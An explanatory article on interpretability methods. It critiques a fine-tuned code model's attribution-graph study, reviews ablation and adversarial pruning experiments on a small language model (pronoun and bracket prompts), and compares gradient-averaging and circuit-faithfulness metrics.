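Kai takes these numbers as evidence of routing, because the fine-tuned model uses three times as many components and directs more of its attention to them. Keys and values account for 21 of the 28 additional components, but their share of the total fell only slightly, from 79 to 76 per cent.

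The last row gives the KL divergence between a model's normal predictions and its predictions after an optimiser has chosen damaging masks for the supposedly unneeded components. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is 0 when they are identical. A higher value here means a less reliable decomposition, so Kai's decomposition of the fine-tuned model is the worse of the two. Keeping more components active normally lowers this divergence, because it leaves the optimiser less to remove. In Kai's comparison, the number of active components and the divergence both rose, for which there are at least two possible reasons besides a change in routing.

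One is incomplete training. Kai trained its decompositions for 1,500 steps and says the original method used 400,000. A run that stops early may leave many gates open that further training would close, and may miss many of the masks that do damage. Kai reports only one decomposition of each model at this layer, so nobody can tell how much the count of 14 would change if the team decomposed the base model again from a different random start. The team calls the numbers "directional, not absolute".

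The other is that the fine-tuned model is more confident about this developer's code because it has trained on it. Suppose a set of masks lowers one token's log-odds by 1 and leaves the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged. The KL divergence is 0.014 if the token started at a probability of 0.039, but 0.080, almost six times as much, if it started at 0.260. Since the training penalises this divergence, it has to keep more gates open in a confident model, even if both models use their components in the same way. Repeating the comparison on code that was not in the fine-tuning data would help separate the effect of confidence from the effect of routing.

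### Circles and edges

For the attribution graph, the team trained a separate decomposition for each of eight layers (0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 27), joined them into one system, and computed integrated gradients for the logit of the predicted token. In Kai's interactive graph, lime components raise that logit and copper ones lower it. The base model has only a few active components on "pub use crate::", all in the value projections. The fine-tuned model has active key, value and MLP components in all eight layers, including at the token "pub", and Kai describes its network of circles as roughly 50 per cent wider.

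The base model's graph explains its prediction of "error" and the fine-tuned model's graph explains its prediction of "config", so some of the difference between the graphs may also come from the change in target token. Computing both graphs for the same quantity, such as the logit of "config" minus the logit of "error", would remove this problem.

The wider activity at "pub" cannot be a response to the phrase "pub use crate::", because "pub" is the first token of the prompt and each position in this model receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The activations at "pub", and any gates computed from them, are therefore the same for every text that begins with "pub". The scores of the components active there do depend on the full prompt. Adding a few lines of code before the phrase would show whether the pattern persists when "pub" is no longer first.

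An edge in the graph connects two components that are active on the same token in adjacent layers. "Adjacent" must mean adjacent among the eight layers with gates, so an edge from layer 4 to layer 8 skips three layers without gates. An edge shows only that both components were active. The team did not measure whether the first affects the second, and both may respond to "pub" independently. In the attribution graphs of Bushnaq and colleagues, by contrast, an edge carries a gradient-based estimate of one component's direct effect on another.

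Kai's edges also never run from one token to another. The model makes its prediction at the last token, "::", and "pub" can influence that prediction only if an attention block moves information between the two positions. The graph has no edge for this step, but the circles' scores include it, since the derivative of the logit passes through the attention blocks.

A higher number of edges is not separate evidence of stronger connections either, because extra active components can add edges even if no component gains influence over another. If the graph has an edge for every pair that qualifies, ten active components in each of two neighbouring layers produce 100 edges, and 15 in each produce 225.

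### Joining eight separate decompositions

Bushnaq and colleagues mask all the layers of their model in the same run and use a single gate network that takes in activations from every layer. Kai trained the eight decompositions independently, with a small separate gate network for each matrix. Each decomposition learned which components its own layer could do without while the rest of the model was intact. Combining the eight sets of gates assumes that components that are unneeded when only their own layer is masked are also unneeded when all eight layers are masked together.

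The backup circuit, F = 6(m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂), shows how this can fail. Suppose component 1 is in layer 8 and component 2 is in layer 12. While layer 8 trains, component 2 is intact, so removing component 1 leaves the logit at 6, and component 1's gate falls to 0. The same happens to component 2 while layer 12 trains. In the joined system both gates are 0, so F(g) is 0 instead of 6. Both components then get a score of 0, and the graph would omit the whole circuit.

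If the two layers were trained together, the masks could remove both components in the same run, and the resulting damage would keep at least one gate open. With gates of 1 and 0, the scores are 6 and 0. These scores account for the whole logit and show at least one of the two components.

Masking an early layer changes the activations that reach the later ones, but the later gates were trained on undisturbed activations. Small errors in each layer could therefore add up. One could check this by setting the masks in all eight layers to their gates at once and measuring the KL divergence from the original model. Kai gives an adversarial divergence for layer 12 but none for all eight layers together.

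Training one layer at a time may also explain why Kai found so few active components. With the other 27 layers intact, a single layer may be nearly dispensable, and the penalty on gates then closes most of its gates. By comparison, the sparsest layer in Bushnaq and colleagues' model has 848 active components, though that model is less than a twentieth of the size of Kai's. The counts also depend on the threshold for calling a component active, which Kai does not state.

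The other 20 layers have no gates, so they stay intact along the whole attribution path. The path starts from a network missing only the gated components in eight layers, and the scores divide up only what those components add to it. A component in layer 10, which has no gates, cannot appear in the graph even if it is the main reason the model predicts "config".

### A "faithful linearization"

The Kai team calls the graph "a faithful linearization of the gate-level Jacobian via integrated gradients". The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every gate. For a single logit, it is one row, the gradient. The phrase is loose because the Jacobian already gives a linear approximation, but it has two sensible readings.

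Linearising a function usually means approximating it by a straight line near its current state. The coefficients are the derivatives at that state, whereas integrated gradients are averages of the derivatives over a path. In the chain circuit, the derivatives at the intact network are twice the integrated gradients, so turning one mask down slightly lowers the logit at twice the rate given by the scores. In this sense of linearising, the claim is wrong for any circuit where the derivatives change along the path.

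Alternatively, we could use the averaged derivatives as the coefficients of a linear formula:

L(m) = F(0) + Σᵢ (Aᵢ/gᵢ) × mᵢ,

where the sum runs over components with gates above 0. Completeness guarantees that L equals F at m = 0 and at m = g, but not for other masks. When component 1 is removed and component 2 is intact, L gives a logit of 3 in both the chain and the backup circuit. The true values are 0 and 6.

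Whether the graph is "faithful" therefore depends on what it is supposed to match. The completeness check can test whether the integral was computed accurately, but Kai reports neither the result of that check nor the number of points. Testing whether the graph identifies the components responsible for "config" requires removing them from the fine-tuned model and measuring the change. The chain and the backup circuit pass the completeness check but fail this ablation test. Kai acknowledges not having removed any highlighted component to see whether the predicted token changes, and calls this the obvious next experiment. No later report of such an ablation seems to have appeared.

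Kai also does not describe the path or the baseline. It refers readers to a public code repository, eren23/coder-interp-tap, for reproducing the study, but the write-up leaves open whether the masks start at 0 and whether they rise in proportion to the gates. These choices can even change the colour of a circle. Take F = −4m₁ + 6m₁m₂, with both gates at 1. If both masks start at 0, the score for component 1 is

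A₁ = ∫₀¹ (−4 + 6α) dα = −1,

so its circle is copper. If both start at 0.5, they average 0.75 along the path, and

A₁ = 0.5 × (−4 + 6 × 0.75) = 0.25,

which makes the circle lime. Removing component 1 from the intact circuit lowers the logit from 2 to 0. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution methods, includes the advice always to justify the baseline.

Kai also does not say how large the remainder Δ was in the published runs, or whether it stayed in place along the attribution path. A large Δ would mean that much of the layer's computation lies outside the components that the graph scores. Kai reports that the subcomponents and Δ add up to the original matrices almost exactly, but the team points out that this is true by construction. In early runs, a bug set the weight of the penalty on Δ to 0.001 instead of 10 million. The team fixed the bug and reran the decompositions,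 and the published numbers come from the corrected runs.

### How far the evidence supports "routing"

The change in output is a direct measurement, though Kai reports it for only one prompt. The control convincingly rules out labels that appear in both models as evidence of what fine-tuning did. The layer-12 counts are weaker evidence that the fine-tuned model needs more components on this developer's code, because short training or greater confidence could also produce the increase.

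The claim that fine-tuning taught the model nothing new goes further than any of this. The base model already knew Rust's syntax and the word "config". But it is a fact about this developer's packages that "config" follows "pub use crate::" in them, and the base model gave that continuation a probability of at most 0.039. Fine-tuning taught the model to expect it. Whether it did so by strengthening existing circuits is a separate question, which one could test on the weights. If the LoRA only turned existing subcomponents up or down, its correction to each matrix should be close to a weighted sum of the base model's subcomponents:

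BA ≈ c₁U₁V₁ᵀ + c₂U₂V₂ᵀ + …

A new association would instead combine an existing V with a new U, and a sum of this kind would generally not reproduce it. Kai's counts of active components in two separate decompositions do not distinguish these cases. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future work could instead decompose the weight difference produced by fine-tuning.

Kai also proposes that a LoRA could serve as a fingerprint of an engineer or a coding agent. The team asserts that two engineers who write almost identical code in the same codebase still train materially different LoRAs, but this study contains only one developer's LoRA. Testing the idea would require several developers and several training runs for each, to check whether LoRAs differ more between developers than between repeated runs on the same developer's code. Kai describes the claim as case-study level and says it is not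 building a product on this experiment alone.

The missing ablations affect the main result, that the LoRA drives routing, although the team maintains that none of the limits it lists changes it. Kai defines routing by which circuits the model uses, but open gates and high scores don't show that the fine-tuned model would stop predicting "config" without the highlighted components.

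## Attribution graphs tested by ablation in a four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues ran the kind of ablation that the Kai team left for later. They drew attribution graphs for a few short prompts, removed some of the highlighted subcomponents from the original model, and recorded how the prediction changed. The results support the highest scores in the graphs, but they also show that a few subcomponents can produce the right word by themselves without explaining well how the full model produces it.

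The model has 67 million parameters, and its training text comes from the Pile, a large public collection. Of the 38,912 subcomponents in the decomposition, only 9,972 have an average gate above one in a million. Training closed the gates of the rest almost everywhere. The average token needs 205 subcomponents, or 2.1 per cent of the 9,972. Bushnaq and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 3. Layer 3 accounts for 92 of the 205 and layer 1 for only 19.

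Even before pruning, these subcomponents do not capture everything the model does. If we keep only the subcomponents with a gate above 0, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12 per cent of its training. With random masks from the permitted range, the figure is 27 per cent.

### Scores on the links

Kai's graph scores the components and leaves the edges unscored. Bushnaq and colleagues score the edges. Each subcomponent UVᵀ has an activation a, the inner product of V with the vector entering the matrix. For a link from a source s to a target t, the score is

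link(s → t) = (∂aₜ/∂aₛ)* × aₛ × gₛ.

The derivative measures how strongly the target's activation responds to a small change in the source's. Multiplying it by the source's activation estimates the source's whole contribution, and multiplying by the source's gate leaves out subcomponents that the model does not need at that token. The target can also be the logit of the predicted token.

The asterisk means that the backward pass stops at every other subcomponent, so the derivative covers only the direct route. For example, let aₜ = 2aₛ + 3aᵤ and aᵤ = 0.5aₛ, with aₛ = 4 and all gates at 1. The ordinary derivative of aₜ with respect to aₛ is 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5, but with the gradient stopped at u it is 2. The link from s to t scores 2 × 4 = 8, the link from s to u scores 2, and the link from u to t scores 6. Removing s lowers aₜ by 14, the direct 8 plus the 6 that passes through u, so even in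 this linear case the score of the link from s to t does not by itself predict the effect of ablating s.

Integrated gradients on gates also multiply a derivative by a gate, but they average the derivative as all the components are scaled up together, and they count every route from a component to one logit. The link score uses a single derivative, taken at the model's actual activations. Apart from the stopped gradient, it is the plain gradient from the hand-worked circuits multiplied by the gate, because a mask m on an activation a gives ∂F/∂m = a × ∂F/∂a at m = 1. It therefore fails where the plain gradient fails, as in the saturation circuit, but it avoids the partly removed networks on the integrated-gradients path, which the gates' training never covers. Link scores do not satisfy completeness, so they need not add up to any particular total.

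The sign of a link into another subcomponent depends on an arbitrary choice made in training, because reversing the signs of both U and V leaves a subcomponent unchanged but reverses the sign of its activation. Links into the output logit do not have this problem, since a logit has a fixed direction.

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that these are attribution graphs, not computational graphs. One could calculate the model's output from a computational graph. A link in an attribution graph records how much one activation influenced another on one prompt, but not the function that connects them. Gradients through a saturated softmax in an attention head also tend to underestimate the effect of ablation.

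How much this matters depends on the matrix. The activations in the query, key, value and first MLP matrices are linear combinations of earlier outputs, apart from normalisation. The second MLP matrix, however, takes its input from 3,072 neurons per layer, each of which can respond to many subcomponents at once. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly measured how often pairs of subcomponents drive the same neurons at the same time. Most pairs in layer 0 overlapped little. Layer 1 had particularly many interactions, which they take as a possible sign that its decomposition went wrong.

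### Pruning a graph for one word

Even a short prompt opens hundreds of gates, because the trained gates have to preserve the predictions at every position and over the whole vocabulary. To find the subcomponents behind a single word, Bushnaq and colleagues learn new gates for that one prompt. The subcomponents themselves stay fixed, and gates that were already 0 stay at 0. An optimiser then lowers the remaining gates as far as it can while keeping the following loss small:

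−ln p(target word).

The subcomponents whose new gates stay above 0 form the graph. Bushnaq and colleagues build the graph in two ways, which differ only in the masks used during the optimisation.

In pruning without an adversary, the masks equal the new gates. The optimiser needs to find a set of subcomponents that gives the target word a high probability when all the others are removed.

In adversarial pruning, half of the loss comes from random masks with values between each subcomponent's gate and 1. The other half comes from masks that an adversary chooses, in four search steps, to make the target word unlikely. The surviving subcomponents must therefore produce the word no matter which of the others remain in place. With only one prompt, the adversary could easily fit its masks to noise, so it is allowed to adjust only the subcomponents whose original gates were open, and the rest get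 random masks.

Both versions reward certainty because −ln p keeps falling until p reaches 1, so a pruned graph can be more confident than the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues found that graphs pruned without the adversary often came close to 100 per cent accuracy. Their method also allows a loss that compares the full output distribution with the original model's, which would penalise this overconfidence.

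### "The princess lost her crown"

The original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Pruning leaves six subcomponents without the adversary and 150 with it.

| Masks | Probability of "her", 6 subcomponents | Probability of "her", 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gates | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial (four steps) | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

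The six subcomponents form two pathways. One starts at "princess" and has four subcomponents. Two are in the layer-0 MLP, and the other two carry gender information through the layer-3 attention block to the position of "lost". The other pathway has two subcomponents in the layer-2 MLP, which respond to the verb "lost" and make an object pronoun more likely. The same pathways have the strongest links in the larger graph, so these pathways matter most by both methods.

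With the six subcomponents left intact, the adversary found partial ablations of the others that eliminated "her" almost completely. The six therefore don't produce the prediction on their own, although the top row of the table alone suggests that they do and that the others are slightly harmful. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six can promote "her" but cannot suppress other pathways that would predict different words.

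The list of six subcomponents also suggests that the small circuit works differently from the full model. The circuit has no query or key subcomponents, so when the masks equal the gates, all queries and keys are zero (assuming the attention matrices have no biases), and attention spreads equally over "The", "princess" and "lost". In the full model, the corresponding query and key subcomponents belong to a general mechanism that attends to the previous token, and the 150-subcomponent graph includes a key subcomponent at "princess" for this purpose. The small circuit delivers the gender information without this mechanism, by averaging over positions. This difference is inferred from the missing subcomponents, and inspecting the attention weights in the masked run would confirm or refute it.

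The strongest link to "her" comes from a subcomponent of the layer-3 attention output. Removing this subcomponent from the original model changes the top prediction to "his". This is direct evidence that the subcomponent causes the choice of pronoun, and the evidence does not depend on the gates being right, because the rest of the model stays intact.

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis on "The prince lost his crown", where the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. Adversarial pruning left 160 subcomponents. With only these, the model gives "his" a probability of 1.000 when the gates are used as masks and 0.383 under adversarial masking. Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess graph, 95 also appear in the prince graph at the same positions. These shared subcomponents include those that respond to the verb, but not those that carry femaleness.

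Pruning without the adversary again left six subcomponents. The four that start at "prince" fire in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only these six subcomponents, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless something contradicts it. The ablation in the full model is better evidence for this than the six-subcomponent run, because it does not rely on a circuit that failed the adversarial test.

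The six subcomponents of the princess circuit also predict "her" on "The lady lost her crown", a prompt the circuit was not pruned for, when the masks equal the gates. With random masks, however, the probability of "her" is only 0.275, compared with 0.969 on the original prompt. Random masks can therefore reveal a weakness on a new prompt that does not show up on the original one, but they are not a substitute for adversarial masks during pruning. Pruning the princess prompt with random masks alone left 14 subcomponents, and adversarial masking again reduced the probability of "her" to below 0.0005.

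### Closing an angle bracket

The other prompt is "< u , v >". After "v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Adversarial pruning leaves 158 subcomponents, many of which seem to specialise in closing brackets and similar symbols. The two with the strongest links to the output, in the second MLP matrices of layers 3 and 2, are the pair from the earlier example of joint ablation. Removing the layer-3 subcomponent lowers the probability to 0.158, removing the layer-2 one lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then shifts probability to other closing symbols, such as a round bracket, so it still predicts a closing symbol but has lost the information about which kind.

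The information about the opening bracket has to reach "v" through attention. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by removing the graph's attention output subcomponents at "v" from the original model, one layer at a time.

| Removed from the original model at "v" | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| Layer 1, all five | 0.015 |
| Layer 2, all fourteen | 0.02 |
| Layer 3, two of three | 0.498 |

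Layers 1 and 2 are both necessary, but removing their subcomponents has different effects. Without layer 2's, the model still predicts a bracket, and the probability of a round one rises from 0.079 to 0.279. Without layer 1's, the most likely token is the end-of-text marker, with a probability of only 0.056. One reason, the links suggest, is that layer 1's output helps form the query layer 2 uses to search for an opening symbol, so the two layers work partly in series.

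The subcomponent left in place in layer 3 shows a weakness of ablation. Removing it essentially destroys the prediction, but Bushnaq and colleagues think this happens because it helps set the usual size of the activations, and they doubt that it does anything sophisticated with the bracket. Mean ablation would be a fairer test because it would preserve that size.

They also removed the five layer-1 subcomponents from the pruned graph. With gates as masks, the probability of the closing bracket stayed at about 1.000, so layer 1 appeared to be irrelevant. Under adversarial masking, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the 0.015 found by ablation in the original model. The adversary alone may account for some of that fall, since it lowered the probability of "her" to 0.443 in the pronoun graph without any ablation. But the ablation in the original model involved no adversary, and its result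 shows that the test with gates as masks was wrong about layer 1.

However, a probability near 1.000 can hide a large change in log-odds. In the original model, removing the layer-1 subcomponents lowers the log-odds of the bracket by 4.4. If the pruned graph started with log-odds of 12, the same drop would lower the bracket's probability from 0.999994 to 0.9995, and both round to 1.000. Reporting log-odds would show whether removing the subcomponents has no effect in the pruned graph or has an effect hidden by the graph's excessive confidence.

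The graph also suggested that the model might close the bracket straight after "u", because the queries at "v" in layers 1 and 3 come from the general previous-token mechanism and do not seem to require a preceding comma. The model does make ">" its top prediction after "u", at 0.119, but not after the comma. This check tests the interpretation of the graph on an input that was not used to produce it.

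Single ablations in the original model cover only four of the 308 nodes in the princess and bracket graphs, and all four have high scores. So they cannot show whether low-scoring subcomponents have hidden roles, or how closely the ranking by link score matches the ranking by ablation effect. Ablating all 308 nodes individually would take 308 runs of a small model.

### The interaction depends on the scale

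The two MLP subcomponents on the bracket prompt act almost independently on the log-odds, as shown in the section on small circuits. The table compares the log-odds scale with two others. The four probabilities correspond to log-odds of 0.19 for the intact model, −1.67 and −1.14 for the single ablations, and −3.03 for the joint ablation. Each table entry is the drop from the intact model's value, and the sums use unrounded values.

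| Scale | Layer-3 subcomponent removed | Layer-2 subcomponent removed | Sum | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.389 | 0.304 | 0.693 | 0.501 |
| Log-probability, ln p | 1.24 | 0.81 | 2.05 | 2.48 |
| Log-odds | 1.86 | 1.32 | 3.19 | 3.22 |

In probability, the effect of removing both subcomponents is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, as if those effects overlapped. In log-probability, the joint effect is larger than the sum, as if each subcomponent partly compensated for the other's absence. The joint effect and the sum nearly match only in log-odds. If the effects were exactly additive on that scale, removing both would leave a probability of 0.048, and the measured value is 0.046.

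The choice of scale matters because the pruning loss is −ln p, and on that scale the interaction between these two subcomponents would be 0.42. Log-odds are better for this question because they have no upper limit as p approaches 1.

This near-independence is surprising, because the graph has strong links from the layer-2 subcomponent to parts of the layer-3 MLP that feed the other subcomponent. In a pure chain, the effects of removing each subcomponent alone would add up to twice the effect of removing both. The direct routes to the output may carry most of the effect, or another interaction may cancel the one in the chain. The link scores do not distinguish between these possibilities, but removing the layer-2 subcomponent while holding the layer-3 MLP's input at its original value could.

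### Sufficient circuits and full accounts

A set of components is sufficient if it produces the output when everything else is gone. A full account also has to explain what the other components do when they are present. A formula with three components shows the difference:

F = 3m₁ + 4m₂ − 4m₃.

The intact circuit gives a logit of 3, and so does component 1 alone, so a graph containing only component 1 reproduces the output exactly. But removing component 2 from the intact circuit lowers the logit to −1, so the graph omits a causally necessary component. Random masks on components 2 and 3 still give 3 on average, so they may not expose the omission. An adversary exposes it by setting the masks m₂ to 0 and m₃ to 1.

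The settings of the two pruning methods also affect the size of the graphs. For the princess prompt, the run that left six subcomponents used a penalty weight of 1.0 on open gates, and the run that left 150 used 0.09, so some of the difference may come from the penalty. The bracket prompt gives a fairer comparison. With a weight of 0.1, pruning without the adversary left 14 subcomponents for the bracket after "v", while adversarial pruning left 162 for the bracket after "u". The 14 subcomponents predict the bracket correctly when the gates are used as masks, but fail completely under adversarial masking. The main route through them runs from the opening bracket to layer 2's attention and bypasses layer 1's, even though the full model needs layer 1.

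Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem affects much of the literature on finding circuits, because most methods search for a small set of components that works when the rest are removed. Their evidence comes from a few prompts in one model, but work on other kinds of circuits also supports their view.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train transformers in which most weights are zero, then prune them to find the part responsible for a simple task. The resulting circuits are small, and many of their neurons correspond to recognisable concepts. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post from a research fellowship run by Anthropic, replicates the main results but presents evidence that such circuits do not match the model's true computations.

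*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a similar failure in a toy model whose real circuit is known. A cross-layer transcoder is a substitute network whose features can write directly to many later layers. In the toy model, it replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. The outputs matched, but the intermediate steps were missing. The six-subcomponent circuit for "her" may be a milder case, since it keeps the path from "princess" to the output but drops the attention mechanism that selects "princess".

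Bushnaq and colleagues do not claim that their larger graphs are complete either. Adversarial masking still lowers "her" from 1.000 to 0.443 in the 150-subcomponent graph, so that graph omits something relevant. They traced only the strongest pathways and did not try to interpret the whole graph.

### How much robustness to demand

The main argument for adversarial masking is that explanations of single prompts should combine into an explanation of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd decomposition. Each text in the data gets its own component, which reproduces the model's output on that text and has a gate of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One last component makes the sum of all components equal the original weights. When the gates are used as masks, this lookup table matches the model perfectly, although it contains nothing about how the model works.

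The lookup table fails when unneeded components are allowed to stay partly in place, because the components for other texts then interfere. In a good decomposition, adding the components needed for one text should not spoil the output on another. We can test this directly with the princess and prince graphs, which together contain 150 + 160 − 95 = 215 distinct subcomponents at particular positions. If we keep all 215 and remove the rest, the model should still predict "her" after the princess and "his" after the prince.

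The decomposition itself withstands only a short search. On a batch of 128 texts, Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the original and masked outputs after searches of different lengths.

| Adversarial search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most ln(50,277) = 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore much worse than a uniform guess, although the adversary has changed only subcomponents that are supposed to be at least partly removable. Adversarial divergence depends so strongly on the length of the search that it means little unless the number of steps is also given. Kai's values of 0.08 and 0.27 are comparable only if both searches were equally thorough. The tests on the pruned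 graphs used four steps, so a longer search might well push the 150-subcomponent graph below 0.443.

Demanding complete robustness might exclude decompositions that most researchers would consider correct, because an unrestricted adversary could exploit the small amount of noise that each unneeded subcomponent adds. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, describes a related problem called interference weights. These connections between components look as if they have a function but are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

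An adversary could exploit such noise to change a prediction. Suppose 9,800 unneeded subcomponents each add 0.01 or −0.01 to a logit at random. Their total typically has a magnitude of about 0.01 × √9,800 ≈ 1. An adversary that keeps only the positive contributions raises the total to about 0.01 × 4,900 = 49, which changes the prediction completely even though each subcomponent has a negligible effect.

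Noise does not fully explain the high divergences in the table. In that test, the adversary had to use the same mask settings for all 128 texts. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced this restriction so that the adversary would find systematic defects rather than noise in individual texts. The adversary still succeeded, which suggests that the decomposition has at least some systematic defects. They accept that it is less robust than they would like and think it could be made much more robust.

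Adversarial ablation can also be too strict because the adversary can remove subcomponents of the same mechanism separately. Removing half of a mechanism may do damage that removing all of it would not. This can happen because Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents into larger components only after training. They do not know how much it affects their results.

They have no settled answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest asking which ablations someone would realistically perform, and on which texts. For example, an engineer who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents needed for biology and expect everything else to stay the same. That engineer would hardly care if a rare combination of masks broke the model on a few unrelated texts.

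This is a reasonable standard for editing, but it is too weak to show that a graph contains every component relevant to a prediction. For that purpose, an adversarial search works best for finding candidates. When it produces damaging masks, one can remove the omitted subcomponents they changed from the original model, one at a time and in small groups. If the prediction changes, the graph omits something important. If only a precise combination of thousands of masks does any damage, noise is the more likely explanation.

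### Editing the model and repeating the decomposition

In one practical edit, Bushnaq and colleagues took a layer-2 subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, and replaced its vector U with one that promotes the letter "o". The edited model tends to turn emoticons into surprised faces. This confirms when the subcomponent responds, which depends on V, but it is weaker evidence of what the subcomponent originally contributed, because the edit replaced the original U.

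Bushnaq and colleagues compared the manual edit's side effects with those of LoRAs trained to make the same change. A LoRA trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit both near emoticons and in other text. A LoRA trained on only ten examples did better near emoticons but worse elsewhere. They say they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it, so the result does not show how well such edits work in general.

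It is also unclear whether a second decomposition would produce the same graphs. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the training from different random starts and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. On a scale where 1 means identical direction, the average similarity was 0.48 for the U vectors and 0.52 for the V vectors, compared with 0.13 for both before training. For whole subcomponents, it was 0.28. They suspect that a network may have many equally valid decompositions.

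In the LessWrong discussion of the work by Bushnaq and colleagues, one participant conceded that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if the model used them all at every token. The gates could not help distinguish these circuits in any run, because every gate would always be open.

An ablation result still holds for the piece of the weights removed, whichever decomposition it came from. But another run of the decomposition may not produce a close counterpart to "the subcomponent responsible for 'her'". Repeating the pronoun ablation with the top-scoring subcomponents of several decompositions would show whether they all identify the same mechanism.

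## Circuits of neurons and learned features in larger models

The Kai team and Bushnaq and colleagues had to train a decomposition before they could score anything. Researchers who study larger models usually skip this step and score attention heads, MLP neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder. These components have no learned gates to scale up from 0, so integrated gradients need a different path, usually from a second prompt or from zero activations. A newer method replaces the path with a single backward pass by changing how derivatives propagate through the network's nonlinear steps.

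### Three ways to average a gradient inside a network

Let x be the list of token vectors for a prompt and x′ the list for a second prompt with a different answer. The blend x(α) = x′ + α(x − x′) moves from the second prompt to the first as α rises from 0 to 1. The activation y of every component in the network changes with α.

In 2019 Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan proposed a score called conductance:

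conductance(y) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × dy/dα dα.

At each point on the path, conductance multiplies the output's sensitivity to y by the rate at which y is changing. If all the information from the input passes through a set of components, their conductances add up to F(x) − F(x′) by the chain rule. Conductance therefore divides the effect of swapping the whole prompt among the components, rather than estimating the effect of patching one of them.

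Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, blend the prompts in the same way but score edges instead of components. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), gives the edge from component u to component v the score

(zᵤ − zᵤ′) · (1/K) Σₖ ∂F/∂(input of v) at x(k/K), for k = 1, …, K.

Here zᵤ is the output of u on the first prompt and zᵤ′ is its output on the second. The score estimates the effect of activation patching on a single edge, where v receives zᵤ′ instead of zᵤ and every other component still receives zᵤ. The older method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses only the derivative on the first prompt.

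We can score a component in the same way by multiplying the total change in its activation y by the average of ∂F/∂y along the path. Unlike conductance, this score ignores where along the path y changes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) call conductance arguably the most principled of these methods, but they consider the simpler average reasonable if y changes at a fairly constant rate.

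Marks and colleagues (2024) interpolate the component's own activation and keep the prompt fixed:

(y − y′) × (1/K) Σₖ ∂F/∂y, with y set to y′ + (k/K)(y − y′).

If only one component moves, the path is the one-gate path from the small circuits, and with enough steps it gives exactly the effect of patching that component. But this would need separate runs for every component. Hanna and colleagues note that the method needs more compute as the model gets deeper, which suggests that in practice all the components in a layer move together. If so, the scores include interactions between components in the same layer.

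A small example shows how much the methods' results can differ. Let the input x rise from 0 to 1, with y₁ = x², y₂ = x, and F = 6y₁y₂.

| Method | Score of y₁ | Score of y₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching one component | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Interpolating one activation alone | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Conductance | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Blended prompts, simple average | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Conductance gives y₁ a higher score than y₂ because y₁ rises mostly late, when y₂ is already large. The simple average doesn't account for this timing, and its scores add up to 5 although the output changes by 6. Integrated gradients on gates would give y₁ and y₂ a score of 3 each.

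### Scoring whole circuits

Researchers mostly use such scores to select a circuit, and they then test the circuit as a whole. They ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. If M is the measured quantity, for example a logit difference, then

faithfulness = (M(circuit) − M(nothing)) / (M(full model) − M(nothing)),

where M(nothing) is the value with every component ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the full model, 1 with everything ablated and 4.2 with only the circuit intact. The faithfulness is then 3.2/4 = 0.8. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the answer.

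A second test is to ablate the circuit and keep everything else. The same formula, applied to the rest of the model instead of the circuit, should then give a value near 0. This number is usually called completeness, but "leftover score" is clearer because completeness is also the name of the unrelated property that attributions add up. We can compute both numbers for the circuits solved by hand, each time proposing component 1 as the whole circuit.

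| Full network | Faithfulness | Leftover score |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, 6m₁m₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, 6(m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂) | 1 | 1 |
| Cancelling pair, 3m₁ + 4m₂ − 4m₃ | 1 | 0 |

The faithfulness score shows that half of the chain is missing, and the leftover score shows that the backup is missing. The last circuit omits components 2 and 3 but still gets a perfect result on both tests. The effects of these components cancel because both tests always remove or keep them together. Adversarial masking would reveal the omission.

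Hanna and colleagues compared the faithfulness of circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG with five steps and actual patching of every edge. They used six tasks on GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. The EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as the EAP circuits overall. On the task of naming the country that a capital belongs to, the gap in faithfulness was at least 0.2 at every circuit size. On subject–verb agreement, EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges. Many of the attention heads it selected had no incoming edge, and it did not give a high score to the essential edge from the token vectors to the first MLP.

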